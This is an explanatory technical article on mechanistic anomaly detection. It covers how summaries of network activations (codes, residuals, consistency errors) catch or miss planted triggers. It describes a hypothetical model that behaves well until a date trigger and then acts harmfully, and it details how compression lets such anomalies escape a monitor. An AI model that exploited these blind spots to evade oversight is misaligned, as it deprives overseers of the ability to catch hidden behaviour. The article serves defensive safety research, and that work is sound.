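# Compression and faithfulness in abstractions for detecting anomalies in neural network activations

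## Activations, anomalous mechanisms and abstractions

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that a neural network reached by a different internal process from the one it normally uses. The idea comes from AI safety research, where one worry is a system whose behaviour looks fine for the wrong reasons. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, compared the task to checking widgets in a factory. The factory measures each widget and holds back any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Nobody has to know in advance what a bad widget looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same approach to the reasoning inside a machine learning system, where it is much less obvious what to measure.

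Researchers can measure a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer takes a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment, computes an update and adds it to the list. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes networks in terms of features. A feature is a direction or other shape in the space of activations that tracks a concept, and that alters the related behaviour when a researcher alters it.

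### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the detection problem in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting at what a model knows but does not report). In his example, several cameras are pointed at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it will predict the same picture if a robber is about to tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. The prediction is correct in either case, but the vault's owner cares a great deal whether the real diamond will still be there.

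Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction and then checking whether it still applies. The normal reason might be that the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the image also stays the same, but only because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way, so the normal reason no longer applies. To find the normal reason, the owner needs a set of cases without tampering. These cases are the trusted data, the inputs on which the detector's builders assume the network behaves normally and to which they fit the detector.

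In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Erik Jenner and collaborators reduce the task to a network, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs, some of which are anomalous. The untrusted inputs are not labeled as normal or anomalous. If they were, one could train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and most of the difficulty would disappear.

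The anomaly is in the mechanism, so the output may look normal and even be correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that answers "airplane" in one case because of the airplane's features and in another because of a small checkerboard pattern, a kind of trigger that researchers plant to create test cases. Checking the answer against the true label does not reveal which happened. An unusual input can also be processed by a normal mechanism. In Xu's example, a network that has learned to add receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If it adds them by the same algorithm, a good detector should not flag them.

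It is harder to say how much the trusted data must cover. Xu and Filan discussed a system that checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well until then, and does something terrible afterwards. If the trusted data stop at day 40, the check gives the same result every time. Xu hoped to flag anything that stayed essentially constant during training and later took another value. This rule catches day 50, but it also flags a harmless model that reads the date 2024 for the first time. Xu thinks such false alarms are tolerable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, because after a million trusted samples they should occur roughly once in a million inputs. That bound no longer holds if the distribution changes.

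### The missing definition of a mechanism

All of this depends on what "mechanism" means, and the word has no agreed formal definition. Barez and colleagues use it for the way activations, the units that represent things in them, or the transformations applied to them are organised so that together they produce a particular behaviour. On that reading, almost any difference in a network's internals between two inputs could count as a difference of mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that some researchers explain behaviour by single neurons, some by feature directions, and some, for networks that compute over time, by trajectories through a space of states. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

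This gap is serious for anomaly detection. Jenner and collaborators call finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, acknowledges that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the organisation has mostly deprioritised this part of its agenda. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that when a model fails, there is still no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong.

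There may also be pairs of mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart. The best candidate in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether n is prime picks a random number a below n and passes n if a^n leaves the remainder a on division by n. Every prime passes, but so do the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, because of a series of lucky cancellations. Someone who knew only the Fermat test would see the same result from two different causes. The example doesn't prove that indistinguishable pairs exist, because better primality tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and Christiano knew of no case where separation is clearly infeasible. He still gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished in a general sense strong enough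 to rule out camera tampering.

In practice, researchers compute a summary of the activations, learn its typical values on trusted data, and treat a large departure from them as a sign of a different mechanism. They use this method in place of a definition of an anomalous mechanism, so the choice of summary determines what counts as an anomaly.

### Codes, residuals and consistency errors

Such a summary is an abstraction, a function τ that maps the full activations h to a simpler description. Its value for one input, z = τ(h), is that input's code. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the strictest kind, in which τ maps the activations of a group of neurons to one of a few values of a high-level variable. A code can also be a list of real numbers.

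If the abstraction comes with a decoder g, which turns codes back into activations, the residual r = h − g(z) is the part of the activation that the decoder fails to rebuild. The third quantity, the consistency error, measures how inaccurately the abstraction predicts the network's next step. According to Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), a good abstraction should give the same result whether we run the network one step and then abstract, or abstract first and then run a simplified step on the code. Real abstractions are leaky, in Jenner's word, so the two results differ, and the consistency error is the distance between them.

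The simplest abstraction in common use keeps the leading principal components, the directions in activation space along which trusted data vary most. Barez and colleagues trace the use of principal components on a language network's hidden states to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work. Suppose two neurons each have mean zero and variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. The first principal component is the direction in which both rise equally, with variance 5 + 4 = 9. The second is the direction in which one rises as much as the other falls, with variance 5 − 4 = 1. Keeping only the first component halves the number of dimensions and retains 9/10 of the variance.

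A detector can score the code, the residual or the consistency error, and each choice loses different information. Suppose the abstraction keeps the first component of the two neurons, and consider two strange inputs.

- The activations (20, 20) lie far out along the kept direction. The code is 28.3, more than nine standard deviations from its mean, so a score on the code catches the input. The decoder rebuilds (20, 20) exactly, the residual is zero, and a score on the residual misses it.
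- The activations (3, −3) lie entirely along the dropped direction. The code is 0, the most ordinary value there is, and the whole vector ends up in the residual. Here the residual score works and the code score fails.

The network's next step determines whether the consistency error detects (3, −3). If the network adds the two neurons together, the abstraction and the network both give 0, so there is no error. If the network passes on only the first neuron, the abstraction still predicts 0 but the network produces 3. The consistency error therefore detects a dropped feature only if the feature affects something the abstraction predicts. It misses features whose effects appear only later or elsewhere. This selectivity can also be an advantage, because a residual in a large network mixes thousands of harmless fluctuations with the one that matters.

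### Distance and AUROC

Turning a code or a residual into a single score requires a measure of how far it is from normal. The usual one is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted mean with each direction scaled by its normal variation. It can be computed along principal components by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on trusted data, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. For the same two neurons, (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both 4.24 units from the mean in ordinary distance. But (3, 3) lies along the direction with standard deviation 3, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.24 / 3 = 1.41, while (3, −3) lies along the direction with standard deviation 1, so its distance stays at 4.24. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore larger for the unusual combination, (3, −3), even though neither neuron has an unusual value on its own at either point.

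To compare detectors, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose two anomalies score 4.2 and 1.9, and three normal inputs score 0.8, 1.4 and 2.3. The first anomaly scores above all three normal inputs and the second scores above two, so the anomaly is higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating the AUROC requires labelled anomalies, so researchers can use it to evaluate a detector on a test case but not to fit one. It also averages over all alarm thresholds. An AUROC of 0.98, which Keenan and colleagues reach or exceed for several kinds of planted trigger in language models, may still mean a great many false alarms where only one input in a million is a real anomaly.

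### Three features and one trigger

A made-up network is enough to show what is at stake in choosing an abstraction. Its activations consist of three independent features, a, b and c, each normally distributed around zero on trusted data, with standard deviations of 10, 2 and 0.1. The network's output is

y = b + 4·max(0, c − 0.5).

Feature a varies most but has no effect on the output, which depends almost entirely on feature b. Feature c affects the output only when it exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations from its mean. Trusted inputs exceed that value about once in 3.5 million times, so c has practically no effect on trusted data. In Xu's terms, c is the check that came out the same way every time in training. A trigger in the input sets c to 1, which adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the output. The output normally varies with a standard deviation of 2, so this shift is no larger than one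 caused by ordinary variation in b, and someone looking only at the output y would have little reason to be suspicious.

Whoever builds an abstraction must decide which features it may drop without having seen the anomaly, and so chooses τ using only the network and the trusted data. τ succeeds if the code, the residual or the consistency error still distinguishes a later input on which the network works differently.

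An abstraction's coarseness and faithfulness are different properties that are easy to confuse. Coarseness depends on how much the code keeps, measured in dimensions or in bits, and the two measures can rank codes differently. Recording only the signs of a, b and c keeps three dimensions and three bits, while recording a alone to ten decimal places keeps one dimension and more than thirty bits, none of them about c. Faithfulness depends on what the code gets right, which can be the values of the activations, the output, or the causal steps between them. The training objectives for these three targets are reconstructive, predictive and causal, respectively.

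Neither property determines the other. Jenner points out in *Research agenda* that two useless abstractions satisfy the consistency condition perfectly. One is a complete copy of the network's state. The other assigns every state the same value, so its prediction of the next value is always correct. To exclude both, Jenner proposes asking for the smallest abstraction that still predicts the aspects of the output one cares about. The prediction requirement is a problem for anomaly detection because nobody can say beforehand which aspect an anomaly will disturb. In the trusted data, c appears to be only faint noise. The evidence that it matters is a term in the network that stays at zero until c exceeds 0.5.

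## What information theory says compression costs a detector

Any detector that uses a code z = τ(h) can also run on the activations h by computing z first, and it will flag the same inputs. A detector built for the activations may not work on the code, because it may use information that τ removes. The best possible detector on the activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector on any code. This is one form of the data-processing inequality.

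### Where the lost bits go

Call the distribution of the activations P on normal inputs and Q on anomalous ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) is the average of log₂(Q(h)/P(h)) over anomalous inputs. It measures, in bits, how much evidence one anomalous input gives on average that it did not come from P. For any abstraction τ, this quantity splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_z‖P_z) + average over anomalous codes z of D(Q(h|z)‖P(h|z))

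The term D(Q_z‖P_z) is the evidence that remains in the code. The other term compares normal and anomalous activations that share a code, and it is the evidence the abstraction loses. Divergences are never negative, so the code cannot hold more evidence than the activations. The abstraction loses nothing when normal and anomalous activations with the same code have the same distribution. The code is then a sufficient statistic for the pair P and Q.

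In the made-up network, suppose the trigger shifts the mean of c from 0 to 1, but doesn't change its standard deviation of 0.1 or affect a and b. One anomalous input then gives 72 bits of evidence on average. A code that records only c keeps all 72 bits, while one that records only a and b keeps none, even though it retains 99.99% of the variance.

If P and Q are both known, a single number, the likelihood ratio Q(h)/P(h), is a sufficient statistic, however many activations the network has. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most anomalies for any given rate of false alarms. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio is about 144c − 72 bits, so it depends only on c. A coarse code therefore does not harm a detector if the code was chosen with the right anomaly in mind.

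Nobody knows Q in mechanistic anomaly detection, and only a code from which the activations can be recovered exactly is sufficient against every possible anomaly. If two different activations share a code, an anomaly can replace one with the other without changing the code. More generally, with any lossy abstraction, an anomaly can preserve the normal distribution of codes but change how the activations vary around each code. No detector can find such an anomaly from the code, even if it is obvious in the activations. For example, if the code keeps a and b, any change confined to c is undetectable from the code.

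The inequality concerns the best possible detector, however, and practical detectors often fall well short of that. Compression can help these detectors, but only if it keeps the directions that the anomaly shifts. Suppose one direction out of 10,000 shifts by five standard deviations. This adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose ordinary fluctuation over 10,000 directions has a standard deviation of about 141, so the shift is lost in the noise. A code that kept only the affected direction would make the shift obvious. In *RDD*, Enttsel, Marchioni and colleagues (2025) accept that detectors often work better in fewer dimensions for this kind of reason.

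### Rate, distortion and the water level

The inequality does not give the size of the loss. Calculating it requires specifying the compressor and the signals. *Anomaly Detection Based on Compressed Data* (Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues, 2023) does this for sensor networks in which a device compresses each reading before sending it, and a detector along the way receives only the compressed version.

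In the model, a normal reading is a list of n independent Gaussian components with mean zero and variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, which are the variances along the principal components. Since anomalies are rare, the engineer fits the compressor to normal readings alone. Distortion is the expected squared distance between a reading and its reconstruction. Rate is the mutual information between the two, roughly the number of bits the device must send per reading. A compressor can approach the lowest possible rate only by encoding many readings together, and the analysis uses the average per reading.

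For Gaussian components, a procedure called reverse water-filling gives the lowest rate at each level of distortion. Choose a water level θ. Every component with variance above θ keeps an error of θ, and the compressor drops every component with variance at or below θ. The totals are

distortion = Σ min(θ, λⱼ)

rate = ½ Σ log₂(λⱼ / min(θ, λⱼ))

In the made-up network, the variances of a, b and c are 100, 4 and 0.01. At θ = 0.01, the compressor uses 6.6 bits for a, 4.3 bits for b and none for c. The distortion is 0.03, or 0.03% of the total variance, which is excellent by the usual standard. But the compressor has erased c, the only feature that reveals the trigger.

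The same compressor also has to process anomalies, for which nobody designed it. Suppose a component has variance λ on normal readings and μ on anomalous ones, and θ is below λ. Before compression the ratio of anomalous to normal variance is μ/λ. After compression it is

u = (1 − θ/λ)·(μ/λ) + θ/λ

This is a weighted average of the original ratio and 1, where a ratio of 1 means the component looks normal. The weight on 1 is θ/λ, the share of the component that compression has erased. As the water level θ rises, that share grows fastest in the components with the smallest normal variance, so differences from normal disappear there first.

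### Two measures of distinguishability

How much the remaining difference helps a detector depends on what the detector's builder knows. Marchioni and colleagues consider an agnostic detector, whose builder knows only the normal distribution, and an aware detector, whose builder also knows the anomalous one.

The agnostic detector scores a reading by how improbable it is under the normal distribution, using minus the logarithm of its probability density. For Gaussian data this score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), plus a constant. The measure Z is the gap between the average score of anomalous readings and that of normal ones, ignoring its sign:

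Z = |Σ (uⱼ − 1)| / (2 ln 2)

The sum runs over the components that survive compression. The aware detector scores a reading by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and J is the gap between the average scores. It equals D(Q‖P) + D(P‖Q), computed on the compressed readings. If the anomaly also varies independently along the principal components, then

J = Σ (uⱼ + 1/uⱼ − 2) / (2 ln 2)

Every term in J is zero or positive, so differences in separate components add up. Terms in Z can have opposite signs and cancel, because a component with too much variance raises the score and one with too little lowers it. J is a sum of divergences, so by the data-processing inequality, further processing of a code cannot increase it. Z describes one particular detector, and extra compression can raise or lower it.

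Both measures are in bits per reading and indicate how quickly a detector gathers evidence as readings arrive. Enttsel (2025) notes in *Anomaly Detection Challenges in Monitoring Applications* that the measures compare only average scores, whereas the AUROC depends on the whole distribution of scores. When Z is zero, the averages are equal, but the two sets of scores may still differ in spread.

### A distortion level that hides the average anomaly

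Since the builder of an agnostic detector does not know the anomaly, Marchioni and colleagues average over all zero-mean Gaussian anomalies with the same total variance as the normal signal, scaled to n. They treat every division of that variance among directions, and every orientation, as equally likely. The average anomaly is then white noise, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The signed version of Z for white noise equals its average over all these anomalies, and J for white noise is at most the average J.

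Their main theorem is that, for white noise, Z falls to zero at some level of distortion short of total loss. With no compression, the components with small normal variance dominate. White noise has far more variance in these components than normal readings do, so anomalies score higher on average. Under compression so heavy that only the largest component survives, anomalies score lower on average, because that component's normal variance is above 1 and white noise has less variance in it. The gap between the averages changes continuously with θ, so it must pass through zero somewhere in between.

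A two-component example shows how abrupt this can be. Let the normal variances be 1.9 and 0.1 and both anomalous variances be 1, so that each signal has a total variance of 2. Before compression, the ratios of anomalous to normal variance are 1/1.9 = 0.53 and 1/0.1 = 10. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 for normal readings and 10.53 for anomalous ones. Dividing the difference by 1.39 gives Z = 6.15 bits. J is also 6.15 bits, because the two measures agree on an uncompressed signal when the total variances match and the anomaly is white.

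| Variance lost | Rate (bits) | Z (bits) | J (bits) | Anomalies the agnostic detector flags at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 6.15 | 6.15 | 35% |
| 1% | 5.45 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 33% |
| 5% | 3.12 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 21% |
| 9.5% | 2.20 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.12 | 0.32 (reversed) | 0.26 | 0.05% |
| 25% | 1.12 | 0.27 (reversed) | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.18 (reversed) | 0.06 | 0.3% |

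At 9.5% loss, the water level is 0.095 and the variance ratios are 0.55 and 1.45. The shortfall in the large component exactly cancels the excess in the small one, so Z is zero. Anomaly scores are still slightly more spread out than scores for normal readings, so the agnostic detector catches 1.6% of anomalies rather than 1%.

At 10% loss, compression has removed the small component. Anomalies now look more normal than normal readings do, and the agnostic detector flags them 20 times less often. J has fallen from 6.15 bits to 0.26, so an aware detector would need about 23 readings to gather as much evidence as one uncompressed reading gives. Knowing the anomaly hardly helps with a single reading, because the best remaining strategy, flagging values unusually close to zero, catches only about 1.3% of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate. The zero in Z is therefore partly due to a weakness of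 the agnostic score, but by then compression has also removed almost all the evidence.

### Simulations in 32 dimensions

Marchioni and colleagues tested the theory on simulated signals with 32 components. One normal signal had equal variance in every direction. The other two had more concentrated variance, roughly equivalent to an even spread over 12 directions and over 4. The three compressors were the theoretical optimum, a projection onto the leading principal components, and an autoencoder (a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it). The anomalies were white noise and 1,000 randomly drawn Gaussian signals.

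One of the two agnostic detectors scored readings by their improbability, and the other was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. Both behaved as the theorem predicts for the two signals with unequal variances. As distortion increased, their performance fell to chance and then recovered with the scores reversed. Anomalies were easier to detect in the more concentrated signal at low distortion, but its detectors failed at a lower distortion. The aware detectors, a likelihood-ratio test and a neural network trained on labelled anomalies, failed completely only at maximum distortion.

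If the normal signal has equal variance in every direction, Z is zero for any anomaly with the same total variance, at every level of compression, including none. An agnostic score of this kind relies on some directions having lower variance than others on normal data.

The recovery beyond the critical point is less useful than it looks. Marchioni and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a detector that reliably scores anomalies as more normal than the normal data gets a high value. Someone with no examples of anomalies would have no reason to reverse the scores, and would be using a detector that does worse than guessing.

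Principal components gave a poorer trade-off between rate and distortion than the optimum, but distinguished anomalies slightly better beyond the critical point. The same happens in the two-component case, where keeping the large component exactly and dropping the small one leaves Z at 0.34 bits and J at 0.31, compared with 0.32 and 0.26 for the optimal compressor when it loses 10% of the variance. The optimal compressor adds error to the component it keeps, which makes what remains of the anomaly harder to detect. Below the critical point, the optimal compressor can do better. Dropping the small component loses only 5% of the variance, and at that distortion the optimal compressor still has a J of 2.94 bits, compared with 0.31.

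The pattern also held for non-Gaussian signals. The researchers used principal components to compress simulated heart traces and vibration readings from a motorway viaduct in Italy, with white noise as the anomaly. The one-class detector again had a critical distortion, at a different level for each signal. They then tried a real fault in the viaduct, a slight change in its natural frequencies. This anomaly is not white, yet detection failed at about the critical distortion found with white noise.

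It is more doubtful how far white noise can stand in for other anomalies. Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues' preprint *Anomaly Detection based on Compressed Data* (2021) states that any possible anomaly comes to resemble white noise as the number of dimensions, n, grows. The journal version proves the weaker result that a suitably scaled distance between a random anomaly's covariance matrix and that of white noise tends to zero. The variances along the anomaly's own principal directions do not converge to 1, since their mean squared deviation from 1 is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which grows towards 1. A random anomaly in a large space still has directions with far too much or too little variance, but they point at random relative to the normal components, so the differences average out. There is no obvious reason for a changed mechanism in a network to be oriented at random, since it acts through whichever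 features the network uses.

### Moving bits to the smallest components

In these experiments the engineer chose the compressor for reconstruction alone. Enttsel and colleagues also require it to support detection. They look for the lowest rate that keeps distortion below one limit and distinguishability above another. The solutions form a surface on which rate, distortion and distinguishability can each improve only if another gets worse. Better detection therefore requires more distortion at a fixed rate, or more bits at a fixed distortion.

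This happens because each component contributes differently to reconstruction and detection. Let ξⱼ be the share of component j that survives compression. Raising ξⱼ reduces distortion in proportion to λⱼ, so reconstruction improves most when compression keeps the components with the largest variance. Against white noise of variance 1, raising ξⱼ changes the signed sum used to compute Z in proportion to 1/λⱼ − 1. For the variances 1.9 and 0.1, keeping a given share of the large component reduces distortion 19 times as much as keeping the same share of the small one, but changes the sum only 1/19 as much. The two components also change the sum in opposite directions, so keeping more of the large one makes the agnostic detector slightly worse.

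When 10% of the variance is lost, the optimal compressor for reconstruction uses 2.12 bits, all on the large component. Dividing the same 2.12 bits equally between the two components raises Z from 0.32 bits to 4.74, in the right direction this time, and J from 0.26 to 4.52, but it also increases the variance lost from 10% to 23%.

Enttsel and colleagues found that, with 32 components, the best compressor moves some bits from the largest components to the smallest, and moves more as the detection requirement gets stricter. Components in the middle get fewer bits, because a component whose normal variance is close to the anomaly's contributes almost nothing to detection. If the engineer knows the anomaly, the bits go to the components whose normal and anomalous variances differ most.

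They then relaxed the assumptions in three tests:

- **Component selection.** The compressor kept a random subset of the 32 principal components, with up to 10,000 subsets tried for each size. Better detection again cost a higher rate or more distortion. The scheme needed more bits than the theoretical optimum for the same result.
- **JPEG.** This image format splits a picture into blocks and stores each as a set of spatial frequencies, rounding some more coarsely than others. The researchers adjusted the rounding for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With reconstruction as the only aim, the high frequencies suffered most. With a detection requirement added, the high frequencies came through better than the middle ones, although the middle ones carry more of a typical image. The anomaly was uniform noise mixed into the images, and the detector used the Mahalanobis distance.
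- **An autoencoder.** The network compressed small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset from 3,072 numbers to 128, each rounded to between 2 and 512 levels. Its training balanced reconstruction against a penalty that pulled the codes of normal images towards zero. The anomaly was blur, and the detector took the Mahalanobis distance of the code. The same three-way trade-off appeared.

The autoencoder is the closest of these to an abstraction someone might train on activations. It is also the loosest test of the theory, because its penalty comes from earlier anomaly detectors and does not compute Z or J. Its results are evidence that a trade-off exists, but they are little evidence of which components the network kept.

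### From sensor signals to activations

None of these studies measured a neural network's activations. They used simulated Gaussian signals, heart traces, vibrations and images, and Marchioni and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to compressors very different from those they analysed. The tests on real signals suggest that the Gaussian assumption matters less than one might fear. Experiments are still needed to show whether the directions in which a real network's activations vary little hold useful evidence.

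The critical distortion also depends on the anomaly redistributing variance without adding any. If the anomaly has more variance than the normal signal in every component, all the terms in Z are positive, so they never cancel. An anomaly that shifts a component's mean by Δ contributes (1 − θ/λ)·Δ²/λ to the sum, which is also never negative. The trigger in the made-up network is a shift of this kind. For feature c, the contribution starts at 100, falls linearly to zero as θ rises to 0.01, and does not recover. By that point, compression has removed 0.03% of the variance.

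The remaining assumption is that the detector has access only to the code. This is natural for a sensor that has to save bandwidth. But a person monitoring a network has the full activations and can also score the residual, which contains the evidence missing from the code.

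## What reconstruction and prediction preserve

The residual contains everything the code dropped, harmless or not, and what that includes depends on the objective behind the abstraction.

### Reconstruction keeps the features that vary most

A reconstructive objective trains an encoder τ and a decoder g together, so that decoding the code rebuilds trusted activations as accurately as possible. The usual loss is the squared error:

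L = average over trusted inputs of ‖h − g(τ(h))‖²

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) uses this loss, divided by the number of dimensions, for both principal components and autoencoders. With principal components, the code contains the activation's coordinates along the k leading directions, and the decoder fills in the mean for the rest. The loss is the sum of the variances of the dropped components. Minimising it drops the components that vary least on trusted data, regardless of how the network uses them.

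In the made-up network, a code with room for two features has to drop *a*, *b* or *c*. The reconstruction error is 100 if it drops *a*, 4 if it drops *b* and 0.01 if it drops *c*. Minimizing the error therefore means dropping *c*, the only feature that reveals the trigger, and keeping *a*, which has no effect on the output.

Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder learns the same subspace as the principal components. Nonlinear autoencoders can follow curved surfaces, but variance still affects what they learn. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found that deep autoencoders trained on images learned the high-variance directions first, and the low-variance ones only if training lasted long enough.

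Low-variance directions can carry useful information, so variance can be a poor guide to whether a feature matters. Balestriero and LeCun trained one classifier on small photographs reduced to their leading principal components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and it reached 45% accuracy. A second classifier, trained only on the trailing components with 20% of the variance, reached 55%. The leading components did much better on images without backgrounds. These results are for pixels, and activations may behave differently.

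### Harmless features in the residual

Once the code drops c, the trigger appears in the residual. How clearly it stands out depends on what else the residual contains. The table gives the squared length of the residual for each number of principal components kept.

| Features in the code | Variance kept | Average squared error, normal | Average squared error, triggered | Spread of normal errors (standard deviation) | AUROC |
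|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| a, b | 99.99% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| a | 96.1% | 4.01 | 5 | 5.7 | 0.63 |
| none | 0% | 104.01 | 105 | 141.5 | 0.51 |

With two components, the residual is c alone. The trigger moves c to 1, which is ten standard deviations from its mean, so any sensible threshold catches it. With one component, the residual also contains b. The trigger then raises the expected squared error from 4.01 to 5, but ordinary variation in b makes the error fluctuate by about 5.7. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector catches only 1.2% of triggered inputs. A coarser code can therefore make the residual less useful for detection as well, even though the residual still contains all the evidence about c.

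Scaling each direction by its normal variation makes the trigger detectable. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the one-component residual is b²/4 + c²/0.01, which averages 2 on normal inputs (standard deviation 2) and 101 on triggered ones.

This remedy weakens as the number of dropped features grows. With 5,000 independent directions in the residual, their ordinary fluctuations would lower the AUROC to about 0.76. Scaling also requires good estimates of small variances. If there are fewer trusted inputs than directions, some directions do not vary in the sample, and the distance is undefined without a correction. The ideal code for residual scoring would keep all the normal variation and drop only what the anomaly changes, but choosing that code would require knowing the anomaly.

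### Anomalies that the decoder rebuilds

Keeping more features causes the opposite failure. In the first row of the table, the code is a complete copy of the activations, so the residual is zero for every input. Autoencoders with too much capacity come close to this. *BoRAD* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies across several classes of normal data, calls this the identity shortcut and treats it as a failure to learn what normal data look like.

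*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on medical images. Its autoencoder squashes every number that passes from encoder to decoder into the range from 0 to 1, then adds random noise. The noise level caps how many bits about the image can reach the decoder, however the rest of the network is designed. The average AUROC over seven datasets was 0.590 with almost no noise and no deliberate corruption of the training images, and 0.805 with the cap in place. The best cap differed between datasets, but performance changed little near it.

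A narrow code only partly solves the problem. Bouman and Heskes revisit a proof that principal component analysis reconstructs every point in the kept subspace with zero error, however far it is from the data. A similar failure can occur in nonlinear autoencoders built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough outside the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear map.

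To demonstrate this on real data, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They then searched the space of codes and decoded a point away from those of the training digits. The image looked like none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training image.

The search makes this a worst case. The images came from the decoder itself, so their low error is less surprising than it would be for images from elsewhere. The failure also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reproduced the autoencoder and used the other seven digits as anomalies. It reached an AUROC of 0.866, so it usually ranked ordinary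 anomalies above normal images, but this doesn't show that it would detect anomalies designed by an attacker.

Yamaç and colleagues also explain why some ordinary anomalies escape detection. Suppose some normal inputs vary only along one direction and the rest only along another. A linear code that rebuilds both groups must keep the whole plane spanned by the two directions, so it also rebuilds inputs that are far along both at once, even though no normal input is like that. In their experiment, the digit 1 behaved roughly this way. The autoencoder rebuilt 1s well from what it had learned about 4s, 5s and 7s, but it made large errors on 8s.

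A code of two numbers was already too small to represent the normal digits well, so narrowing it further would not have helped. Widening it to nine numbers raised the AUROC to 0.893. The best version, at 0.929, combined several changes, including a penalty for faithfully reconstructing artificially perturbed digits. Such a penalty reliably protects only against anomalies similar to the perturbations the builder tried.

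An anomaly can even make the residual smaller than normal. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which keeps its codes close to a simple probability distribution, on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur settings, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The code lost fine detail, which blurred images mostly lack, so the squared error under the strongest blur was roughly one ninth of the error on sharp images. Similarly, if the code in the made-up network kept only a and an anomaly held b at zero, the expected squared error would fall from 4.01 to 0.01.

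All these failures occur because the reconstructive objective requires the reconstruction error to be low on the training data but doesn't constrain it elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the ideal as an error that rises as inputs become less probable under the training data.

### Codes that predict a target

A predictive objective keeps whatever helps to predict a chosen later quantity y, such as the network's output. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the standard formulation, which minimises

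I(h; z) − β·I(z; y)

I(h; z) is the number of bits the code keeps about the activations, and I(z; y) is the number it keeps about the target. The constant β sets how many bits about the activations the code can add for each bit it gains about the target. At β = 0, every activation gets the same code. As β grows, the code keeps finer distinctions between activations, but only the distinctions relevant to y.

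Reconstruction requires choosing a measure of distortion, and Tishby and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing the features. In the information bottleneck, the choice of target determines the measure. The distortion from encoding activation h as z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of y given h and the distribution of y given z. Two activations that imply the same thing about y can share a code without distortion, however far apart they are. For example, a transcript is a good code for speech if the target is the words, but a poor one if the target is the speaker's identity.

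A code z is sufficient for a target y if I(h; y | z) = 0, meaning that someone who has z learns nothing more about y from the full activations h. A sufficient code is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient code. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the coarsest code that loses no information about y.

On trusted data from the made-up network, y almost always equals b, so a code that predicts y keeps b and drops both a and c. Dropping a is useful because the network does not use it to compute the output. A detector on a reconstructive code would flag an input with a = 60, which is six standard deviations from the mean. But the network computes the output for that input exactly as usual, so a detector of anomalous mechanisms should not flag it.

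### The consistency error and the expected answer

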